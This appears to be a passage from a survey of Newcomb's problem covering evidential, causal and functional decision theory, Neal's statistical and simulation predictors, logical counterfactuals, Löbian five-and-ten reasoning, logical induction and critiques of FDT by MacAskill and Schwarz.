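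Nobody can play both games at once. Suppose R = 0.99 and the agent sets x at 0.5. By the laws of probability, she one-boxes with probability 0.99 if the predictor expected it and 0.01 if he didn't, but Realist's game requires these two numbers to be equal. In general, if x is strictly between 0 and 1, they are equal only when

R × R = (1 − R) × (1 − R),

which means that R = 0.5 and the predictor is guessing. The exceptions are an agent who is certain to one-box and an agent who is certain to two-box, since neither choice then varies with the prediction. Wolpert and Benford admit in a footnote that one-boxing is the better of these two strategies, so an agent who insisted on satisfying both sets of assumptions would one-box.

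A later paper, *Newcomb's problem isn't a choice dilemma*, accepts this diagnosis but offers "a crucial correction" to the proof, according to *New publication in Synthese*, an announcement from the research centre ICFO. The revised proof uses the symmetry of independence. Setting the two factorings equal shows that P(prediction | choice) = P(prediction) exactly when P(choice | prediction) = P(choice). Two-boxers supposedly accept the second equation because the choice and the prediction are causally independent, while one-boxers reject the first because the prediction is accurate. The two camps therefore hold incompatible assumptions about a single joint distribution.

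Wolpert and Benford draw two further conclusions, both of which they kept in the published version of the argument, *The lesson of Newcomb's paradox* (2013). One is that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant, since the games conflict for any R above 0.5. Accuracy above 0.5 makes no difference to that conflict, but it can change what a player should do. If R is 0.5003, for example, Fearful should two-box as well, because EDT recommends one-boxing only above a slightly higher value of R.

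The other conclusion is that the order of events is irrelevant. The mathematics has no time variable, so the predictor could make his "prediction" after the choice, or even watch the agent choose. Fearful would worry that he might see her choice, while Realist would be confident of hiding it.

### Why a joint distribution is not enough

Realist's game doesn't contain a skilled predictor. The prediction is correct with probability q for one-boxers and 1 − q for two-boxers. These probabilities add up to 1, but in Newcomb's problem they must add up to 2R, which is more than 1. Neal makes this objection in words, arguing that if we treat choice and prediction as independent, we discard the predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of the problem.

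Two-boxers don't need to make that assumption. They hold only that the choice doesn't cause the prediction. The two can still be correlated through a common cause, such as the agent's disposition in the structural equation model, but neither game includes such a cause. As in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, a causal decision theorist can accept Fearful's whole joint distribution and still two-box, so the factorings don't explain why the two camps disagree.

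The claim about time order has a similar weakness. The machine that fills the box after the agent chooses has the same joint distribution as the predictor, yet CDT gives different advice in the two cases. Wolpert and Benford think causation is controversial and count it as a merit that their solution doesn't use it. But without causation, their mathematics can't represent the fact that two-boxers consider decisive, which is that the agent's choice doesn't affect what is in the box. They also concede that in conventional game theory, Fearful's game would require the agent to move first, contrary to Newcomb's story.

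### A credence about who moves last

Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb’s paradox*, makes the order of moves the missing piece of information. In his game, the predictor first fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and then the agent chooses. She gives probability p to the possibility that the predictor will see her choice and be able to change the contents before she collects. All he cares about is being right, so if he gets this second move, he will fill the box for a one-boxer and empty it for a two-boxer. If c is the amount he put in at first, an agent who values every dollar equally expects

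one-boxing: (1 − p)c + pM

two-boxing: (1 − p)c + T.

The first term is the same in both lines, so she should one-box if p is at least T/M, which is 0.001. She one-boxes if she thinks the chance of a second move is 1 in 500, and two-boxes if she thinks it is 1 in 2,000.

The predictor's accuracy follows from this model and doesn't have to be assumed. If he knows p, he can work out what the agent will do and get the contents right the first time. The agent with p = 0.002 then receives the million and the agent with p = 0.0005 receives $1,000, even if there is no second move. If he doesn't know p, but it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, he can fill the box for everyone and still be right 99.9% of the time.

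The predictor's foresight can fail if the agent likes risk. Suppose she values an amount of money by its square. Weber's formulas then give two thresholds for p, one at a millionth and the other at about 0.002. If p lies between them, she would one-box if she expected the box to be empty at first and two-box if she expected it to be full. The predictor therefore risks being wrong whether he first fills the box or leaves it empty.

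Under the model, an agent with even slight doubts about the rules should one-box, for the same reason as the agent who suspected a trapdoor. But in Nozick's story the predictor can't change the contents, so p is zero and the model implies two-boxing by dominance. Evidentialists reject that dominance argument, so the model doesn't resolve the original dispute.

One might still ask whether an agent could believe that p is zero. P. McKay argued in 2004 that an extraordinarily reliable predictor would give the agent reason to suspect clever cheating, or some causal influence that she had ruled out. On this view, p should rise above 0.001 long before R reaches 1.

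### Whether the story is coherent

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb’s Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, objects that McKay isn't free to retell the story in a way that removes the puzzle. He thinks that the link between choice and prediction is meant to have no explanation, and that the problem has no right answer because it is a disguised paradox of self-reference. He reconstructs it from two statements:

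1. I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
2. The demon predicts whatever I choose.

Together they imply that I choose the opposite of whatever I choose. Slezak compares this to the Liar paradox, which arises from sentences like "This sentence is false." Maitzen and Wilson argued in 2003 that a full description of the problem leads to an infinite regress. Jeffrey once treated the problem as a serious threat to Bayesian decision theory, but by 2004 he no longer considered it a genuine decision problem. He compared it to Escher's staircase, on which someone who keeps climbing returns to the start.

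The two statements are inconsistent, but the first isn't part of Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer takes both boxes and a one-boxer takes one, whatever the prediction was. Neither is trying to defy the predictor, and neither could do so reliably, because the prediction is hidden. The second statement also assumes a perfect predictor, but EDT and CDT conflict even when the predictor is only fairly good.

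Slezak himself proposes a laboratory version. Electrodes on the scalp would detect the brain activity that precedes a conscious decision by around 400 milliseconds, and a computer would fill the box or leave it empty in that interval. He says this would present the same choice as Newcomb's problem, but if so, that choice could hardly be incoherent. Neal objects that this setup would leave the agent less than half a second to deliberate after the prediction, whereas the problem requires her to have ample time.

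### Neal's conditions and a statistical predictor

The best test of whether the problem is well specified is to specify it completely and see whether the theories still disagree. The statistician Radford Neal attempted this in August 2026 by listing thirteen conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem. The participants are people, some of whom choose one box and some both. The predictor is part of the physical world and can't see the future. He examines each participant, makes his prediction and fills the box before she gets time to think, with pencil and paper if she likes. She cares only about the money from this one occasion.

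Two conditions matter most for the mathematics. The first requires the prediction to be correct with the same probability R for one-boxers and two-boxers, as judged by an outside observer. The second applies to the participant's own beliefs. If B is everything she knows, then

P(correct | one-box and B) = P(correct | two-box and B) = R.

She may know about her education, her headache and her first inclination, but this knowledge may give her no reason to think that R doesn't apply to her.

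The second condition is easy to violate. Neal discusses a story by Viger and two co-authors in which a game-show oracle is right 99% of the time. A philosophy student takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. The oracle had asked her only whether she studied philosophy, and her classmates had just laughed at a contestant who one-boxed, so she could have worked out before choosing that her box was empty. Her choice gave her no further evidence, so EDT would also have recommended taking both boxes.

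An ordinary predictor can meet the first condition by sorting people into groups. Suppose 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor expects everyone to do what most of their group does, he is right about 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. He can make both rates 77.0% by also predicting one-boxing for a random 13.9% of the larger group. The table gives this example and two others from Neal, with the expected utilities under EDT.

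| Groups, as shares of the population | Share of each group that one-boxes | Highest possible R | EDT: one-boxing | EDT: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20% | 5%, 55% | 0.770 | $770,000 | $231,000 |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 80%, 10%, 70% | 0.707 | $707,000 | $294,000 |
| 10%, 90% | 40%, 0% | 0.941 | $941,000 | $60,000 |

In the last row, the predictor expects one-boxing from about 94% of the smaller group, although most of that group two-box. He has to do this because that group contains all the one-boxers.

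To collect the data, the predictor would have to deceive people. Answers to hypothetical questions are a poor guide to what people do when a million dollars is at stake, so he would convince a sample of people that they faced a predictor with an accuracy of, say, 0.8, and record their choices. If those choices didn't allow an accuracy of 0.8, he would try a lower figure on a new sample, and continue until he could achieve the accuracy he announced. Neal thinks someone with "ample funds and flexible ethical principles" would face only ordinary difficulties in doing this.

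A 1992 experiment by Shafir and Tversky provides some evidence that this kind of prediction would work. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions, and 65% of them one-boxed for small stakes. The program didn't exist, but the experimenters found afterwards that a simple rule using the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, because the experimenters chose and tested it on the same 40 people.

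Whether the second condition holds depends on what the participant knows. In the first row of the table, suppose she knows every number but not which group she is in. If she one-boxes, her probability that the box is full is

(0.8 × 0.05 × 0.139 + 0.2 × 0.55 × 1) / 0.15 = 0.77,

where 0.15 is the share of the whole population that one-boxes. This is R, as the condition requires. If she learns that she is in the larger group, the probability of a full box is 0.139 whatever she does, and EDT recommends two-boxing.

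In an intermediate case, R is 0.7 and she knows her group but not how its members tend to choose. If the two groups are of equal size, Neal shows that she should still assign a probability of 0.7 to the prediction being correct. If their sizes are 80% and 20%, the probability is about 0.72 for someone in the larger group and 0.63 for someone in the smaller. These probabilities are still far above EDT's threshold. Private knowledge is harder to deal with, because a participant who thinks of an unusual argument for two-boxing may doubt that a predictor who knows only her group could have foreseen it. Neal concedes that nobody can guarantee the condition for real people, but he needs only a case that we can imagine without supernatural powers.

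EDT and CDT still disagree now that the story includes the predictor's method, his error rates, the order of events and the participant's knowledge, which answers the charge of incomplete specification.

### Two boxes against statistics

Neal thinks that the right choice against the statistical predictor is to take both boxes, and he argues for this through a simpler, impersonal problem. The predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. He fills every participant's box if most people in the population one-box, and otherwise leaves every box empty. Participants know only that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and they consider these equally likely. A participant who sees herself as typical and decides to one-box should therefore be 80% confident that she is in the majority and will find the million:

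(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

EDT tells her to one-box. Yet all the boxes have the same contents, so every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer. Unlike in the usual problem, the one-boxer can't cite her winnings as evidence that she chose well.

An evidentialist can reply that if many such populations play, half of each kind, one-boxers will win $800,000 on average and two-boxers $201,000. Two-boxers do better within each population but worse overall, because most of them are in populations with empty boxes. The example makes the causal structure vivid, but it doesn't show that an agent should compare herself with her neighbours instead of with everyone who faces the problem.

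Neal then returns to individual predictions and imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, reading, diet and much else. The predictor is right 80% of the time, and the participant doesn't know whether he uses library records, church membership or bowling scores. Neal thinks that if she knew exactly how these facts were connected to her choice and the prediction, she would clearly do best to take both boxes. Since this is true whatever the connections are, Neal concludes that she should take both boxes even without knowing them.

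Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, rejects this last step. Before the participant learns how the connections work, her choice is evidence about the contents of the box, and afterwards it isn't. These are different decision problems, and Ahmed thinks that assuming they must have the same answer begs the question against EDT. Neal replies with a version of the smoking lesion in which the lesion affects how people make decisions, not how much they want to smoke, so the tickle defence doesn't apply. EDT would advise an agent to pay for a test for the lesion and then to smoke whatever the result. Neal finds this clearly irrational. The example has some force, but it depends on the intuition that information is worthless if the agent will do the same thing whatever she learns. For an evidentialist, the test has a further effect, because without it smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

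### One box against a simulation

Neal doubts that statistics could make R as high as 0.9999. A participant's choice may depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation, and no earlier participant will have had quite the same brain. He concludes that the predictor would have to simulate her thoughts and surroundings in detail. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of her physical state, and nobody knows whether a rougher copy would be accurate enough.

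He also assumes functionalism, the view that anything carrying out the same mental processes as a person has the same kind of mind, so the simulation is conscious and has the participant's thoughts. While deliberating, she can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one, so she gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. Neal assumes that she wants the real participant to get the money, whichever she is.

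If she is real, one-boxing costs $1,000. If she is simulated, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real participant's box. According to CDT, the advantage of one-boxing is therefore

0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500.

R doesn't appear in this calculation. EDT also recommends one-boxing, but by a margin of $999,000 × R, because it treats the choice as evidence of what the other copy does. When R is close to 1, this margin is nearly twice the one calculated above. If the predictor instead runs three simulations and follows the majority, a participant who two-boxes with a probability of about 1 in 6,000 has an expected payoff eight cents above the million.

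CDT applies the same rule in both cases. The participant knows that her choice can't affect the box's contents if the predictor uses statistics, but she thinks it might if the predictor uses a simulation. If s is her probability of being the simulation, one-boxing is better when sM exceeds (1 − s)T. This holds whenever s is above 1/1,001, so s can be far below 0.5. The threshold is almost the same as in Weber's game, where she also one-boxes because her choice might determine what is in the box.

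The conclusion depends on several disputable assumptions. If the simulation isn't conscious, the participant knows she is real, and Neal would then advise her to take both boxes. If the simulated participant doesn't care what the real one receives, CDT recommends two-boxing and EDT one-boxing, as before. Neal also allows that a participant's uncertainty about whether she is real or simulated may violate the conditions of the problem, in which case he thinks a Newcomb problem with near-perfect prediction is impossible.

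That impossibility would come from human psychology, not from probability. If people fell into two equal groups, and 1% of the first group and 99% of the second were one-boxers, the statistical method would reach an accuracy of 0.99 without simulating anyone. A participant who didn't know her group would then face the original problem with R = 0.99, and under CDT she should take both boxes.

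## Evaluating decision procedures instead of acts: functional decision theory

Neal's participant one-boxes when the predictor simulates her because she might be the simulated copy. Another argument for one-boxing doesn't require her to be unsure which copy she is, or the copy to be conscious. If the predictor has run the same reasoning she is about to use, both runs must give the same answer, as two working calculators both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. She can therefore ask which answer this reasoning should give wherever it is run, a question Savage's framework cannot express.

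In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) turn the question into a rule for making choices. They wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of advanced AI, but they intend their theory (FDT) for human agents as well.

### Intervening on the procedure's output

In FDT, a decision is the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes the agent's beliefs, aims and observations as inputs. Anything else that computes this function, or models it accurately, also depends on the output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It includes causal dependence but not mere correlation. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

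The rule is to choose the output with the highest expected utility, where

FDT: EU(A) = Σ P(outcome | do(output = A)) × U(outcome).

In the structural equation model of Newcomb's problem, D now stands for the output of the agent's decision procedure instead of her disposition. CDT sets only the act, but FDT sets D, which changes both the act and the prediction. With R = 0.99, the box is full with probability 0.99 if the output is one-boxing and 0.01 if it is two-boxing, so one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

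These are also EDT's figures, but the two theories disagree about the smoking lesion. The gene doesn't model the agent's reasoning, so setting the decision procedure's output doesn't change the probability of cancer, c. With the utilities used earlier, smoking is worth 1 − 1,000c and abstaining is worth −1,000c, so FDT recommends smoking. One-boxers can therefore explain, as Nozick demanded, why Newcomb's problem differs from the disease case. Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction with a test that a causal decision theorist can accept. Before the prediction, she would accept a binding commitment to one-box, because it would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would refuse a binding commitment not to smoke, because it wouldn't affect whether she has the gene.

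FDT and EDT also disagree in a case where the tickle defence doesn't help. A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor then sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He explains that he sent it because either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying is proof that she has no termites, so EDT recommends it. But whether she has termites doesn't depend on her decision procedure. If the chance of termites is p, she loses p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 on average if her procedure is to pay, and only p × $1,000,000 if it is to refuse. FDT therefore recommends refusing, as does CDT.

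In the dominance argument, the two-boxer varies the act while keeping the prediction fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 although the sum is still 7336. They argue that every way of supposing a different act has its own version of dominance, so dominance can't settle which way is right. This weakens the two-boxer's argument, but FDT's own way of supposing also needs a defence.

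### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Yudkowsky and Soares use a version of the Prisoners' Dilemma in which an agent plays against a psychological twin. The two choose in separate rooms and know that they reason the same way.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

As in Lewis's version, the payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. CDT therefore recommends defecting, and both twins receive $1,000. FDT treats the choice as setting the output of the procedure that both twins run. Each twin receives $1,000,000 if that output is "cooperate" and $1,000 if it is "defect", so FDT recommends cooperating. EDT does too, because cooperating is evidence that the twin cooperates.

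The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal and later published his objections. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he suggests that a causal decision theorist can get cooperation by changing what the agents want. Suppose each twin values the other's money as much as her own. If the other cooperates, cooperating yields a joint total of $2,000,000 and defecting yields $1,001,000. If the other defects, cooperating yields $1,001,000 and defecting yields $2,000, so cooperation dominates. This may explain why people are right to cooperate in ordinary life, but it doesn't help the twins in the problem, who are selfish.

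### Mechanised causal graphs

FDT's rule combines two changes to CDT, which a newer kind of causal model separates. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) pair each ordinary variable with a second variable, called its mechanism, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of the act is the agent's decision rule, and the mechanism of the prediction is the predictor's method of forecasting her act. An arrow runs from her decision rule to the predictor's method because the forecast depends on how she decides.

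Theories can then differ in whether they condition or intervene, in whether they do so on the act or on the rule, and in what kind of causation the arrows represent. FDT's formula becomes

EU(r) = E[U | do(rule = r)],

where E stands for the expected value and the arrows represent logical dependence as well as physical causation.

| Theory | Operation | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
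|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Condition on the act | one-box | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Condition on the rule | one-box | cooperate |
| CDT | Intervene on the act, physical causation | two-box | defect |
| Updateless CDT | Intervene on the rule, physical causation | one-box | defect |
| Updateful FDT | Intervene on the act, logical causation | one-box | cooperate |
| FDT | Intervene on the rule, logical causation | one-box | cooperate |

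"Updateless" theories also evaluate a rule without considering what the agent has observed. This makes no difference in these two problems, because she observes nothing relevant before she chooses.

The row for updateless CDT shows that intervening on the rule instead of the act is enough to produce one-boxing without logical causation, because a different rule would have physically caused the predictor to make a different forecast. But it isn't enough for the twins. Their rules come from the same source code, and a physical intervention changes the rule in only one twin, while a logical intervention changes what the code produces everywhere. A causal decision theorist can accept the whole graph and still two-box, arguing that an agent standing in front of the boxes can no longer change the rule that the predictor examined.

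The theories also need different evidence. EDT's probabilities can come from watching similar agents choose, and CDT's from a randomised trial that assigns acts to agents in a way the predictor can't foresee. For FDT, MacDermott and colleagues know of no experiment, even in principle, that would show what the world would be like if a piece of code gave a different result everywhere. They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, because it needs only correlations and seems to disagree with FDT only on problems whose definitions philosophers question, such as the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call that problem confused. In a population that follows EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking couldn't be correlated with the lesion.

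### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Suppose the agent's procedure returns "one-box". The proposition that it returns "two-box" is then logically false, like 6288 + 1048 = 7337. Ordinary probability theory gives every logical truth probability 1, so this proposition has probability 0, and conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero. Imaging doesn't work either, because the proposition is true in no possible world. The Rényi–Popper measures that Joyce used for acts of probability zero allow an agent to suppose something she is sure won't happen, but not a contradiction.

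FDT therefore needs logical counterfactuals, statements about what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator that revises the agent's probabilities to fit the assumption that some logical sentence is true, but they say they don't know how to define one. Instead, they require the agent to start with a graph of what depends on what, including the outputs of computations, and they apply Pearl's interventions to it. The Newcomb calculation above was easy because the graph already had an arrow from the output to the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares say that perhaps the largest open problem for their theory is how to derive such graphs from observation and experiment.

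Schwarz doubts that the problem has a solution of the kind FDT needs. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, supposing that the procedure returns "two-box" implies that the opaque box is empty, but also that it contains a million and a round square. If they work differently, the agent must stay certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out. Her revised degrees of belief then break the laws of probability, which require her to be certain of anything that follows from what she is certain of.

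Unlike EDT and CDT, FDT currently has no representation theorem. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that Joyce's theorem covers FDT because it leaves the kind of supposition open. But Joyce requires the revised beliefs to obey the laws of probability, and Schwarz points out that FDT's apparently don't. Joyce also requires that supposing an act makes it certain. FDT can fail this requirement, because supposing that the procedure would refuse a blackmailer can make it unlikely that the agent is blackmailed at all, and so unlikely that she refuses.

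Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from a conjecture that may turn out to be contradictory. The comparison is limited because those mathematicians don't yet know whether the conjecture is false, whereas an FDT agent has to evaluate two-boxing even when she is nearly certain that her procedure returns "one-box".

Logicians have made some progress on conditionals with impossible antecedents. In the standard theories of Stalnaker and Lewis, all such conditionals are true. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, want "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" to be true and "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" to be false. They add impossible worlds and sort them into two layers. Worlds in the first layer, such as one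 where gold has atomic number 50, break metaphysical laws but obey classical logic. In the second layer, logic may fail. A conditional is true if its consequent holds in every world that a selection function picks out for its antecedent. In the stronger of their two systems, the function must always pick out at least one world.

The logic doesn't specify which worlds the function picks out, so it doesn't settle what the opaque box would contain if a one-boxing procedure returned "two-box". In the second layer, the truth of a complex sentence need not follow from the truth of its parts. FDT also needs probabilities for these worlds, but Huang and Wen's semantics provides only truth conditions.

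### The five-and-ten problem

One might hope to avoid these questions by having the agent reason about her own code in ordinary logic. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show how badly this can go wrong in a problem without a predictor. An agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money. She is a program that knows its own code and the code of its environment, which simply pays out whatever she takes. She looks for a proof of a sentence of the form

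"if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y".

If she finds a proof with x greater than y, she takes the $5. Otherwise she takes the $10. If she searches for long enough, she always takes the $5, even though the procedure looks safe.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

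1. Suppose P is provable. The agent will find the proof and, since 5 is greater than 0, take the $5.
2. She then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. She doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well, because in ordinary logic "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own formal system can carry out this reasoning.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
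6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let Q be the sentence "if Q is provable, then P". If Q is provable, the system can prove that it is, and combining that proof with the proof of Q gives a proof of P. By the theorem's assumption, P is then true. This shows that if Q is provable, then P, which is Q. We have therefore proved Q, so Q is provable and P follows.

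The agent has made no logical error. The statement she proved is true, but only because she takes the $5, and she can't learn from it what the $10 would have been worth. Thinking for longer doesn't help. If she instead searches for proofs from the shortest up and acts on the first informative one, she takes the $10 in this simple case. But if the environment is harder to predict, the misleading proof may be the shortest.

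Löb's theorem can also help agents. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's code. Suppose each of two programs cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will. If "both cooperate" is provable, each finds a proof and cooperates, so by Löb's theorem "both cooperate" is provable, and both cooperate. Unlike the twins, the programs needn't be identical. But reasoning about proofs can cause problems besides the five-and-ten problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form self-referring sentences of this kind, and offers two logics that avoid the inconsistency.

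Uncertainty about one's own act removes the division by zero but doesn't guarantee sensible expectations. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray reverses her choice, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. If she nearly always takes the $1, taking the $100 is a sign that a cosmic ray has hit her, and EDT values it at about −$900. She therefore keeps taking the $1, and her expectations are accurate.

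She could learn what the other option pays by occasionally choosing at random. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this works only if she can't predict when she will do it, and that an unpredictable act may have different results from a habitual one. An applicant for a job as a security guard might get away with a random theft that no interviewer could foresee, but she wouldn't get the job if she had a habit of stealing. In Newcomb's problem, a habitual one-boxer who two-boxed at unforeseeable moments would get $1,001,000 each time, and might wrongly conclude that she should always two-box.

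### What logical induction adds

An agent with limited computing power doesn't know every logical truth, so she can be uncertain about her own output before she has worked it out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) develops a theory of such uncertainty. Each day, a computable process assigns every sentence of a formal language a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true. A separate process gradually proves theorems. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss.

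Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this criterion. For any one trader, one can find prices at which it would not trade. The algorithm combines more and more traders into a single "supertrader" and sets each day's prices so that the supertrader would not trade. For example, if no efficient method can predict remote binary digits of π, their prices must settle near 0.5, because otherwise a trader could profit by betting against them.

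This gives a mathematical meaning to uncertainty about whether a procedure will return "one-box". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, calls it a partial solution. The theory doesn't supply logical counterfactuals. The agent can condition on an output while its probability is above zero, but conditioning is EDT's kind of supposition. Once she has learned to predict that she always takes the $5, every bet on what the $10 would pay is void. No trader can profit by correcting a false price for such a bet, so the agent can go on believing that the $10 is worth nothing.

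### Learning from the options actually taken

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the problem by never asking what reward an untaken option would have given. Their agent faces a series of decisions. In each, she chooses an option, estimates her reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then learns the reward only for the option she chose. She also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends options and promises rewards.

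An agent is rational in their sense if she meets two conditions. First, her estimates must not exceed her rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis infinitely often promises more than she estimates, she must have tested it by taking the options it recommends, and the total shortfall of the rewards from what it promised must grow without limit. Someone who always takes the $5 and meets the first condition violates the second. If $10 counts as a reward of 1, she earns 0.5 each time, so her estimates can't average more than 0.5 in the long run. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 and promises 1 would then exceed her estimates infinitely often, but every test of it would yield 1, so there would be no shortfall.

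Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses for each decision. The highest bidder determines the choice, pays the amount it promised and receives the reward. No hypothesis can bid more than its wealth, so those that promise too much lose influence. A small regular allowance ensures that even a hypothesis with a poor record gets further tests.

In a series of Newcomb problems with a perfect predictor, if rewards are scaled so that $1,001,000 equals 1, one-boxing always pays about 0.999 and two-boxing about 0.001. When a hypothesis recommends one-boxing and estimates the reward at 0.999, the reward never falls short, so from some point on the agent must estimate her own reward to be at least that high. Since she may not overestimate on average, she must also earn that much on average, which requires one-boxing in nearly every round. The same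 argument leads identical twins to cooperate, because whenever one cooperates, so does the other.

The theory also handles a problem that no agent who knows all logical truths can solve. One option pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and nothing otherwise. Whichever option she knew she would choose, the other would be better. But an agent who learns from rewards finds that the second option pays nothing whenever she takes it, so she settles on the first.

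Oesterheld and colleagues note that their agents generally side with EDT in Newcomb-like problems. The guarantees hold only in the long run, so they can't guide someone who meets the predictor once. They also allow many outcomes when two different agents play each other. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, for example, the agents can learn to cooperate, but they can also end up arbitrarily close to constant defection, because the theory guarantees each player only the payoff she could secure whatever the other did.

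### When two processes run the same procedure

FDT can apply to a single choice only if there is a fact about whether the predictor's process and the agent's depend on the same output. The philosopher William MacAskill denies that there is one in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary calculator doesn't. The two compute different functions if the sign means "negative" in that country, but the same function in different notation if it means "positive". MacAskill thinks the physical facts don't determine which description is right, and so don't determine whether a simulation runs the agent's procedure. Looser standards make the problem worse, because under some of them even part of the US economy might happen to count as running it.

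In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Demski concedes that this is a serious challenge. But he argues that anyone who thinks a mind is a kind of computation already needs facts about which computations are running, for example to decide whether an organism is suffering. His reply shows that the difficulty isn't unique to FDT, but it gives no criterion for deciding which computations the calculators are running.

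MacAskill also argues that most predictors don't run the agent's procedure. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. Neal's statistical predictor is of this kind. FDT would presumably treat the link between nationality and choice as a mere correlation and recommend two-boxing, whereas EDT recommends one-boxing if the correlation is strong enough. Demski is willing to accept two-boxing in some such cases, but suggests there may be a partial dependence between the agent's procedure and the Scots' choices. If 10% of Scots decide as they do because of a fairy tale that also shaped the agent's reasoning, a different output from her procedure might mean that they would choose differently too.

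MacAskill objects that the line between these two kinds of predictor creates an implausible jump. If a brain lesion that affects both the agent's choice and the contents of the box were changed little by little into a predictor who reasons about her, at some point a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one. Demski replies that every theory has such switching points, since an option worth 1 beats one worth 0.999. But the options in his example are almost equally good at the switch, while in MacAskill's, with R = 0.99, one-boxing goes from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $979,000 better.

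An agent who is unsure whether the dependence holds can avoid the jump. If she gives it a probability of s, one-boxing is better when

s × $979,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000,

that is, when s is above about 0.00102. As the process comes to look more like a predictor, s rises gradually and so does the value of one-boxing. On this calculation, FDT would recommend one-boxing even against many statistical predictors. It assumes, however, that there is a fact for her to be unsure about, which is what the calculators call into question.

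### Choosing a certain loss

Both critics also object to FDT's advice when the agent already knows the result of each option. In a case that MacAskill calls Bomb, she must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will certainly kill her if she takes it. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because he expected her to choose the right one. He would have put no bomb there if he had expected her to choose the left one. He errs once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT recommends the left box, because if her procedure returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and there would be no bomb. MacAskill finds this absurd, since the agent can see the bomb. He proposes a minimal requirement that an agent who is certain what each option will yield should choose the one that yields most.

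In a milder example from Schwarz, a blackmailer will ruin the agent unless she pays $1, and she will never face a similar threat again. FDT recommends refusing, because a procedure of refusing makes blackmail less likely. Schwarz replies that she is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail isn't among her options. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises that the other accepts.

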